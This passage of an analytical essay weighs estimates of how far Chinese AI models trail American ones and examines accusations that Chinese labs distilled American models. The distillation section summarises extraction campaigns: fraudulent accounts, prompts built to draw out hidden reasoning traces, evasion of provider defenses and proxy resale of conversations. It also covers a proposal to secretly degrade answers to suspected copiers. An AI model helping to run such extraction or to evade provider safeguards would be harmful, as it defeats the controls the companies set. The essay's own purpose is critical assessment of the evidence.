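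In March 2025, OpenAI used DeepSeek to support a longer list of demands. In its proposals for the White House's AI action plan, it said DeepSeek showed that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It asked the federal government to override state AI laws and protect AI companies' right to train on copyrighted material. It also called DeepSeek "state-controlled", mainly on the grounds that Beijing could compel the company to manipulate its models. That possibility is a reason for concern, but it is weak evidence that the state already controlled DeepSeek.

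OpenAI was right that the lead had narrowed by then, as Epoch's data below show. But to justify an exemption from copyright or state law, OpenAI would also have had to show that those laws would slow American labs enough to matter.

### One lag, several policies

Lab leaders and officials have since put the lag at anything from "nanoseconds" to most of a year, usually while asking for something.

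| Date | Speaker | Statement | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | DeepSeek's model is close to US models 7 to 10 months older | Competes with DeepSeek; wanted tighter chip controls |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI will keep a smaller lead than in previous years | Competes with DeepSeek; was raising money for data centers |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | The US lead is "not wide" | Wanted relief from state laws and copyright claims |
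| April 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | China is right behind the US | Had just lost sales in China to new export limits |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Perhaps three to six months | Was defending sales of US chips abroad |
| November 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | China is "nanoseconds behind" | Still wanted to sell chips to China |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Perhaps "a matter of months" | Competes with Chinese labs |
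| January 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | The gap may be widening | Had just taken his company public |
| July 2026 | Howard Lutnick, US Commerce Secretary | Moonshot's Kimi K3 is behind the leading US models | Oversees export controls and promotes US technology |

Amodei and Huang drew opposite conclusions from a small gap. Amodei thought China was close enough for extra chips to decide the race. Huang thought China was so close that the controls had failed and were only driving customers away from American companies. A short lag can make both policies sound more urgent, so neither man had much reason to exaggerate the lag. They disagree about what China would do with more American chips, which no estimate of the lag can settle.

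Tang's remark deserves more weight than most because it went against his interest. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had listed its shares in Hong Kong on January 8, days before he spoke, and the founder of a newly listed company would normally want investors to think it was catching up. He may have wanted more government help with chips, but the remark still made his own product look worse.

Think tanks in Washington have also used the lag to call for government action. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited Epoch's estimate of a seven-month lag when he asked Congress to act against Chinese theft of American AI. His *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) argued that the lag was too consistent to come from independent innovation and that distillation would naturally explain it. But Epoch's estimates are not very consistent, ranging from 4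 to 14 months, and a developer with fewer chips might also trail by several months without copying anyone. According to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the Center for a New American Security put the lag at 3 to 12 months and wanted the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release.

### How to measure a lag

A capability lag is a difference between two dates. Pick a score on some test, find the first Chinese model to reach it, find the first American model to reach it, and subtract:

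lag(score) = first Chinese date − first US date

The score should cover more than one test, because labs are good at different things. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks. Its statistical model estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the AI models together, so that a success on a hard test counts for more. Epoch AI publishes the resulting scores with release dates, which makes it possible to work out the lag by hand:

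| ECI score to reach | First US model | First Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135.2 (o1-preview's score) | o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 20, 2025 | 130 days |
| 139.3 (R1's score) | o1, December 17, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 20, 2025 | 34 days |
| 142.3 (o1's score) | o1, December 17, 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, July 25, 2025 | 220 days |
| 146.8 (o3's score) | o3, April 16, 2025 | None by December 17, 2025 | At least 245 days |

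R1 was therefore 34 or 130 days behind, depending on which score is used for the comparison. OpenAI's models improved sharply between o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 in December, and R1 scored between the two. It easily beat o1-preview, but o1 had passed R1's level only a month before R1's release. Someone who wants R1 to look good can cite the 34-day lag, while a critic can point out that DeepSeek took longer to match o1 itself.

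Another method avoids the jumps by converting the gap in points into time. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. R1 was 2.95 points below o1 when it came out, which is about two and a half months of progress at that rate.

Small errors in the scores can shift the measured lag by months. DeepSeek released an updated R1 on May 28, 2025. It scored 141.7, half a point below o1, and Epoch's uncertainty range for that score is about five points wide. If it had scored half a point higher, DeepSeek would have matched o1 after 162 days, and the third lag in the table would have been two months shorter.

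The oldest comparison is even more sensitive to small differences in score. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. DeepSeek-V2 came within a third of a point in May 2024, almost 14 months later, but no Chinese model in the data exceeded GPT-4 until September 2024, after 18 months.

The lag in the last row was still growing when the data ended. Averaging only the gaps that have closed leaves out the longest current ones and makes the follower seem to catch up faster than it does.

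### Why a 3% gap can be nine months

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. Some American sources also report small gaps. Stanford's AI Index has the top American model leading by 2.7% in March 2026, Business Today (2026) reports, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap as almost completely closed. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

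These figures needn't contradict each other. On Epoch's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a gap of 13%, yet OpenAI released GPT-5 almost 14 months after Anthropic released Sonnet. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Epoch chose 130 and 150 as the scale's fixed points, and if it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the gap would be 40%, but the releases would still be almost 14 months apart.

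The gap between two models' scores can also shrink because both are close to the test's maximum. If the best American model scores 98% on an exam and a Chinese model scores 95%, the gap is three points, no matter how much better the American model is on harder questions.

### What Epoch and METR found

Epoch AI found in January 2026 that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months. The shortest gap was four months, which matches the 130 days between the releases of OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's claim in March 2025 that the gap was "narrowing" was therefore reasonable given the evidence at the time. The gap then widened again, as Chinese labs took seven months to match o1 and longer to match o3.

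In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January. This compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, though Chinese labs make most of the strongest open models. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. The closed models may have improved faster than that in 2026, or the difference could come from averaging over uneven releases. Either way, the lag in months doesn't by itself show how large the gap in points is.

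METR's measure, the "time horizon", is closer to practical work. It is how long a human expert needs for software tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2025 METR tested four DeepSeek models and two Alibaba models, running each eight times on 131 tasks and adding a set of shorter ones. DeepSeek's V3 had a horizon of 18 minutes, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was six months older. DeepSeek's updated R1 reached 31 minutes. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Sonnet had a horizon of 29 minutes, which makes the lag about seven months. OpenAI's o3 was already at 92 minutes.

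METR's estimates are very uncertain. Its range for the updated R1 runs from 13 to 64 minutes, which includes the original R1's 27 minutes, so the test could not show that the updated model was better. METR also spent only about one working day per model on getting the best performance out of it, less than it had spent on some earlier models. That may have made the Chinese models look worse than they were.

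METR has published less on this since. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR lacks the capacity to test every release. As the forum user louismegatron noted, METR's newer dataset included no Chinese models as of spring 2026.

The same user objected to METR's comparison on the grounds that Chinese models are cheap enough to run twice. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a model that succeeds half the time gets to 75% with two attempts. But this works only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded and the failures are independent. A model that fails because it doesn't understand the task will probably fail the same way again.

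### What the US government found

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models and found them behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, to be the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American models.

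CAISI's most detailed estimate of the lag is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026 (CAISI 2026). It used nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight. It scored models with a statistical method used for student exams, as Epoch's index does. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability.

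On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 was closest to GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and CAISI put the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek's own results made V4 look about as good as models that were two months old.

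The choice of tests accounts for much of that difference:

| Benchmark | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
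| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly no | 79% | 63% | 46% |

CAISI next evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

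Moonshot then released Kimi K3 on July 16. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a site where users vote on which model's answer they prefer. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that the US was 6 to 12 months ahead, and that K3 suggested this lead had collapsed.

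A week later CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only hacking and gave a less flattering result. One test gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

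This was good evidence that K3 had not caught up in hacking, which matters a lot for safety, but it provided no evidence about writing, mathematics or ordinary programming. Axios's headline and Lutnick's claim, based on the report, that K3 was behind in general were therefore too broad. The joint assessment is labeled preliminary and gives no estimate of the lag in months.

### Objections to the measurements

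Chinese labs may tune their models to well-known tests. Results on the six benchmarks above seem to support this, since V4 does well on three public ones and badly on the two that labs can't easily train on. But V4 also does badly on the hacking test, which is public. Leading models already score near the maximum on the three tests where V4 does well, so the gap there would be small even without tuning. Both explanations are probably partly true, and CAISI's data can't show how much each contributes. American labs have the same incentive to tune, and a private test guards against tuning by either country's labs.

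Evaluators may also be biased. CAISI belongs to a department that enforces export controls and promotes American AI. When its first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Lutnick said in the press release that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That is a good reason to check CAISI's work, which holds up fairly well. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4's results. It ran the models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and it reproduced a score DeepSeek had published. For GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from Z.ai that raised the mathematics scores by 5 to 10%.

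CAISI has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to Lutnick, including that V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Outsiders can rerun the public tests on the same weights, but they would need CAISI's questions to rerun PortBench.

Epoch is independent of the government but has had its own conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid for its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Still, Epoch, METR and CAISI have different funders and methods, and all three have found lags of around six to eight months. Their agreement supports that estimate, but less strongly than three separate measurements would, because at least two of them use some of the same public benchmarks.

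Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) cautions that Epoch's index and METR's concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and labs can easily train models. Chinese developers' lag in other work could be longer or shorter.

The blogger gleech thinks the lag is longer, partly because few people outside China use Chinese models. Together they had 19% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. Customers could also avoid them for other reasons, such as habit or distrust of China. Gleech also argues that Chinese labs have too little computing power to have matched American models. That is a reason for suspicion, but it can't outweigh a direct test of what the models do.

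The hardest problem is that labs wait different lengths of time before releasing models. If an American lab keeps a model for six months before releasing it and a Chinese lab releases one after two weeks, a public lag of six months is a true lag of almost a year. If the Chinese lab waits longer, the true lag is shorter than the public one. A claim about "where China is" usually means the best model that anybody in China has, but all of these evaluators compared released models or ones that American labs had given them.

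### What the tests cannot reach, and what Nature's reviewers did

Test scores cannot establish how many chips DeepSeek owns. V3 needed at least the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported, but the model would be the same if the company had 50,000 more in another building. Tests also cannot establish what a model cost to develop. Even CAISI's cost comparison uses the prices that DeepSeek and OpenAI charge customers, and either company could be selling at a loss. Tests reveal even less about the Chinese government's plans, because a lab could publish a strong model as part of a state race to AGI or as a private company looking for customers.

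Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 on September 17, 2025, after eight specialists had reviewed it. The paper's supplement gave a cost for R1 for the first time. It was $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s at the same $2 per chip-hour used for V3. The figure covers only the additional training that turned V3 into R1, so it has to be added to V3's $5.6 million, and it leaves out the same costs as the V3 figure.

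DeepSeek also acknowledged in the supplement that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip that the US had barred from export to China in 2022, and had used them for early experiments. This corrected the impression that DeepSeek had only H800s, but it doesn't establish smuggling, because DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the ban. In response to the accusation that it had trained on OpenAI's outputs, DeepSeek denied deliberate copying, but the reviewers had no way to test the denial.

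The paper made the method behind R1 much clearer but did not settle the main disputes over money and chips. The reviewers could judge whether the training method made sense, and other groups had by then got similar methods to work, so a low cost for that stage is believable. But nobody asked the reviewers to audit DeepSeek's purchases. DeepSeek could have answered the question about its 50,000 chips with invoices, but if any of the chips had come through intermediaries, the invoices would have shown the US government which intermediaries to shut down.

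## Accusations that Chinese labs copied American models

Nature's reviewers could not test DeepSeek's denial that it had deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, because OpenAI held the records of who had queried its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have since accused a growing list of Chinese developers of the same thing. They tend to treat three claims as one: that somebody sent American models huge numbers of suspicious queries, that a particular Chinese lab was responsible, and that the answers explain the lab's progress. Outsiders have good reason to believe that the queries happened, but less evidence about who sent them and very little about how much the answers helped.

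### How outputs become training data

To distill a rival's model, a lab collects prompts, sends them to the model, saves the answers and trains its own model to predict them piece by piece. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, describes this as a form of synthetic data. Distillation in its original, narrower sense trains one model on the probability that another gives to each possible next word. Commercial services don't reveal all those probabilities, so a rival has to train on the text of the answers.

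The most useful text is often the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its answer. American labs mostly hide it, so a copier has to find prompts that expose it. A copier can also use the stronger model to grade attempts by the copier's own model, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error.

Labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic object when competitors distill their models without permission, which the two companies' terms of service forbid.

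Only the American lab has logs of the prompts, payments and internet addresses, and only the lab that sent the queries knows whether it trained on the answers and how much its model improved. Companies that resell access may also have evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that many Chinese users reach American models through proxy services, some of which save and sell their customers' conversations. A lab that buys these conversations may not appear in the American company's logs, and *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) considers this trade harder to stop than direct querying.

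### From R1 to the White House memo

OpenAI made its first accusation in January 2025, within days of R1's release. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had noticed people it linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface in the autumn of 2024. OpenAI also began to raise the matter privately, according to a Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times (2026).

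On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defenses. The memo linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees, The News reports. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says OpenAI made the memo public. But the press reports described methods without giving quantities.

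Google's Threat Intelligence Group published its own report the same day, describing a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently so that somebody could reproduce it in languages other than English. Google blamed such attacks on private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any. Mahmood cited the report when telling Congress that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies, but Google had not specifically accused Chinese companies in it.

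Anthropic gave much more detail on February 23. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three labs:

| Lab | Exchanges | What the queries targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, data analysis, computer use and vision |
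| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It published useful counts and descriptions, but did not release the logs or give dates for the campaigns.

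The White House made a similar accusation on April 23. In a memo quoted by PC Gamer, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, wrote that the government "has information indicating" industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities, mainly in China. That wording leaves open whether the information came from intelligence agencies or from the labs that had already complained. TechRadar reports that the State Department then sent its diplomats a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

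### The accusations since June 2026

In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*). By September, it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak rate Anthropic reported, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the additional 122 million would have taken about six weeks. Either the campaign ran close to its peak for much of the summer, or Anthropic had also traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

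Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese labs. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports a total of almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, so Alibaba accounted for about three quarters of the exchanges.

On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), described distillation as the "core" of the companies' development strategy. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

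| Accusation | Disclosed | Kept private | Who else saw evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2025 | Suspicion of DeepSeek | Logs and the reasons for the suspicion | Microsoft |
| OpenAI memo, February 2026 | Methods of evasion; a link to DeepSeek employees | Logs and proof of the link | Unclear |
| Google, February 2026 | Over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning | Logs and the culprits' names | Unclear |
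| Anthropic, February 2026 | Counts and targets for three labs; types of evidence | Logs, dates, proof of effect | Other labs, cloud providers and authorities received technical indicators |
| White House memo, April 2026 | A general charge against entities mainly in China | The information behind it | Government; it promised to share with US labs |
| Anthropic letter, June 2026 | Counts and months for Alibaba | Logs and proof of effect | Unclear |
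| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Six firms, the models they queried and the abilities they wanted | Logs, sources, proof of effect | Unclear |
| Anthropic report, September 2026 | Larger counts and several case studies | Logs and its own research on the effect | Authorities and industry partners received some intelligence |

### Whether the queries happened

Anthropic's counts are probably about right as a record of traffic. The company can see its own service, and it repeated the charge in a letter to senators, where a false number could do it serious harm. The numbers are also embarrassing, because a company that wants to look secure would rather not admit that one customer it had banned made 151 million exchanges. Anthropic had a particular reason to worry about this. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) asked how well a frontier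 lab can defend its lead if competitors can copy it.

Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, a clue that outsiders can observe directly. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* attributes this to training on Claude's outputs, especially its reasoning. This is decent evidence that the training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how much or whether the lab included it on purpose, because the web is full of chatbot answers.

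The purpose of the queries is less certain. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build the infrastructure for developing its models, and that Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude while those customers thought they were using Kimi. Both would break Anthropic's rules, but a programmer's request for help with a bug isn't necessarily training data. The 151 million exchanges aren't broken down by purpose, so that figure is an upper limit on what Anthropic saw Alibaba collect for distillation in those months.

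### Who sent them

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions and cites IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, partners who saw the same actors on their own platforms. It says metadata led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic has not published enough for readers to judge these links, which would be strong if the metadata included work email addresses but weak if it included only a common name.

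For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the queries with MiniMax's public product plans. It also reported that nearly half the traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This is weaker evidence than the match with MiniMax's plans, because plenty of heavy users would switch to a better model within a day.

The proxy services make it easier to attribute queries to the wrong customer. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who traces an account to a proxy therefore still has to work out which customer sent which query.

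It is also hard to decide what counts as a lab's campaign. Lambert thinks the DeepSeek queries came from a small team that much of the company knew nothing about. He has no special access to the logs and could be wrong, but Anthropic would have trouble distinguishing a few researchers with fake accounts from a small project that management had ordered.

The government's agreement makes the attributions more believable, but perhaps not by much. Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation behind the September advisory. The agencies may have relied on the companies' own findings. The advisory also contains a plain error. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them came out after R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, after the stated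 period. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies may have meant later versions and got the end date wrong. Even so, the error was careless, and readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on the agencies being careful.

An accuser's silence is also weak evidence of innocence. In June 2026 the investor Kevin Xu argued on his blog, Interconnected, that China's independent labs distill because they lack data, while labs inside large technology companies can get data from those companies' other businesses. Xu allowed that the large companies might distill too, but reasoned that Anthropic would have named them if it had caught them. Anthropic accused one of them, Alibaba, of distillation the same month.

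### How much the answers helped

Lambert tried to estimate the effect from Anthropic's February counts. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives:

- **MiniMax and Moonshot together:** 16.4 million exchanges, or roughly 160 to 410 billion tokens
- **DeepSeek:** 150,000 exchanges, or roughly 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens

For comparison, the Olmo 3 team trained its model on about 20 billion tokens of example answers after the initial training. Lambert concluded that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough data to improve their models meaningfully, while the amount DeepSeek collected would have a negligible effect. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to the abilities of any of these labs.

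Lambert himself points out that the number of examples is a crude guide to how much they matter. In his later piece he puts a typical set of example answers at around a million prompts, and 150,000 would be a sizeable share of that. DeepSeek's own paper describes using only thousands of worked examples to start R1's reasoning training, so even a small stolen collection could matter if it was good. But DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero without such examples, and it learned to reason through trial and error. That makes copied reasoning traces an unlikely explanation for R1's main advance, although V3, R1's base model, might still have learned from OpenAI's answers.

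Lambert also thinks distillation is becoming less important. Copied answers help most early on, when a lab is teaching its model a new skill. After that the model has to learn from its own attempts, which takes a lot of computing power, and another company's answers can't replace that step. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and researchers have sometimes made a model worse by training it on the wrong teacher's outputs.

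The agencies say in their advisory that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect on K3's training. Anthropic reported one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, so Moonshot may well have queried Fable 5. But queries made in the last weeks of K3's development might have contributed nothing to the finished model. Moonshot's dated training records could settle the question, but no American company has them.

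Anthropic reported in September that its own research had found "significant uplift" from distillation in programming, reasoning and similar work, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. This is relevant evidence, but Anthropic gave no figures or methods. Without exposing any customer, it could train one copy of an open-weight model on Claude's outputs and another on the same amount of other data, then publish both scores. The results would show only how much distillation can help, since a lab with good alternatives would gain less.

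Among the accused companies, a large effect is most plausible for Alibaba. On Lambert's assumption about length, 151 million exchanges would contain at least 1.5 trillion tokens, and Anthropic describes a system for turning Claude's reasoning into training data for three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of all six companies' strategies needs much more evidence. The agencies inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can copy on a huge scale and still get most of its progress from its own work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider industry.

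### What the accused have answered

DeepSeek gave its most specific answer in the supplement to its Nature paper. It said that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. That is quite possible and would explain why a model sometimes sounds like ChatGPT, but it would not explain the fake accounts or the methods of getting around OpenAI's defenses that OpenAI described five months later.

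Much of the rest of the defense has come from people outside the accused companies. China's embassy in Washington called the White House's charge "pure slander". Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article on Anthropic's June letter. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic says so too, but its complaint was about fraud and unauthorized copying.

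Critics also compared Anthropic's complaint with the company's own copyright settlement with authors, as Fortune (2026) did in February. The comparison may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it is irrelevant to whether the accounts were fake.

No accuser has taken the matter to trial, where a judge could order both sides to produce records, as happened with OpenAI's emails. A Chinese specialist told Caixin Global that American companies preferred lobbying because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The companies may also have wanted to keep their detection methods private.

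### The decisions and requests

American labs had commercial reasons to restrict copying whether or not the accusations were accurate. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users in September 2024, four months before R1 was released, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Lambert thinks fear of distillation also explains why Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning. Academic researchers lost a source of data as a result, because some early work on reasoning had used Gemini's traces.

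Anthropic cites national security as its reason for not selling Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. After finding the February campaigns, it tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had often exploited. Those checks depended much more on the accounts being fraudulent than on which lab was behind them. The agencies' advice to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers is riskier, because a lab that wrongly suspected a legitimate customer would give that customer worse answers without saying so.

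Sanctions depend much more on naming the right company. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that on April 22, the day before the White House memo, a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. In June, Anthropic asked for government help against Alibaba, when existing export controls did not cover distillation.

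In February Anthropic also argued that distillation strengthens the case for the chip controls it already supported, because large-scale copying takes advanced chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from IAPS, asked the White House to address the link between distillation and chip controls. Anthropic's argument is partly right, because a lab needs chips to train on copied answers and, given Lambert's point about practice, many more afterward. But Lambert also describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since the American company's chips produce the answers. To that extent, distillation eases a shortage of chips.

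American companies disagreed about what should follow. In July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter with Meta, Microsoft and others that urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorized copying. Nvidia and Meta, which releases open-weight models, both had an interest in this position. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and accused Moonshot two months after signing. A company can consistently oppose broad restrictions on open models and object to fake accounts.

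### Close, but only by copying

American labs have cited how close China is as a reason to build faster and relax regulation. Anthropic also argued in February that Chinese labs' apparently rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Kratsios wrote that distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" and fall short of the originals (quoted in Defense One, 2026). A company can seem to describe Chinese labs as close when it wants urgency and as far behind when it wants to defend export controls.

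A Chinese lab can have a model nearly as capable as the American ones and still depend on copying, in the sense that it would fall further behind if the copying stopped. If a copied model can help someone write malware, it is as dangerous as it would be if its developer had invented every part of it.

The combined claim isn't very useful unless it leads to predictions that could fail. If copying explains most of the progress, a Chinese lab should fall further behind after American labs cut off its access, unless it can buy transcripts elsewhere. It should also do worst at skills for which it had no American answers to copy. DeepSeek V4's poor results on private tests fit that prediction, but ordinary tuning to public tests could also explain them.

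A steady lag of several months is even less informative because, as Epoch AI has argued, labs with less computing power can keep up by replicating what richer labs invent. They can do much of that by reading papers and hiring people. A model that learns from a stronger one can also overtake it. Lambert points out that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of its larger Opus, and he attributes this partly to Anthropic distilling Opus well internally.

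## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Labs have used claims about rivals to raise money, bring products forward and ask governments for help. Some labs also have safety frameworks under which a competitor's behavior can change which safeguards the lab has to apply. Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of them indicated they might take competitors' models into account: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

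### What marginal risk measures

A model's marginal risk is the difference it makes to the total:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, meaning what the world would look like without it. A lab can compare a new model with human experts, the AI of 2023, its own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose a model without safeguards would raise the yearly chance of some attack from 1% in a world without AI to 3%, a marginal risk of two percentage points. If a rival has already released an equally helpful model without safeguards, the chance is already 3%, and the new model might add nothing even though its abilities are the same.

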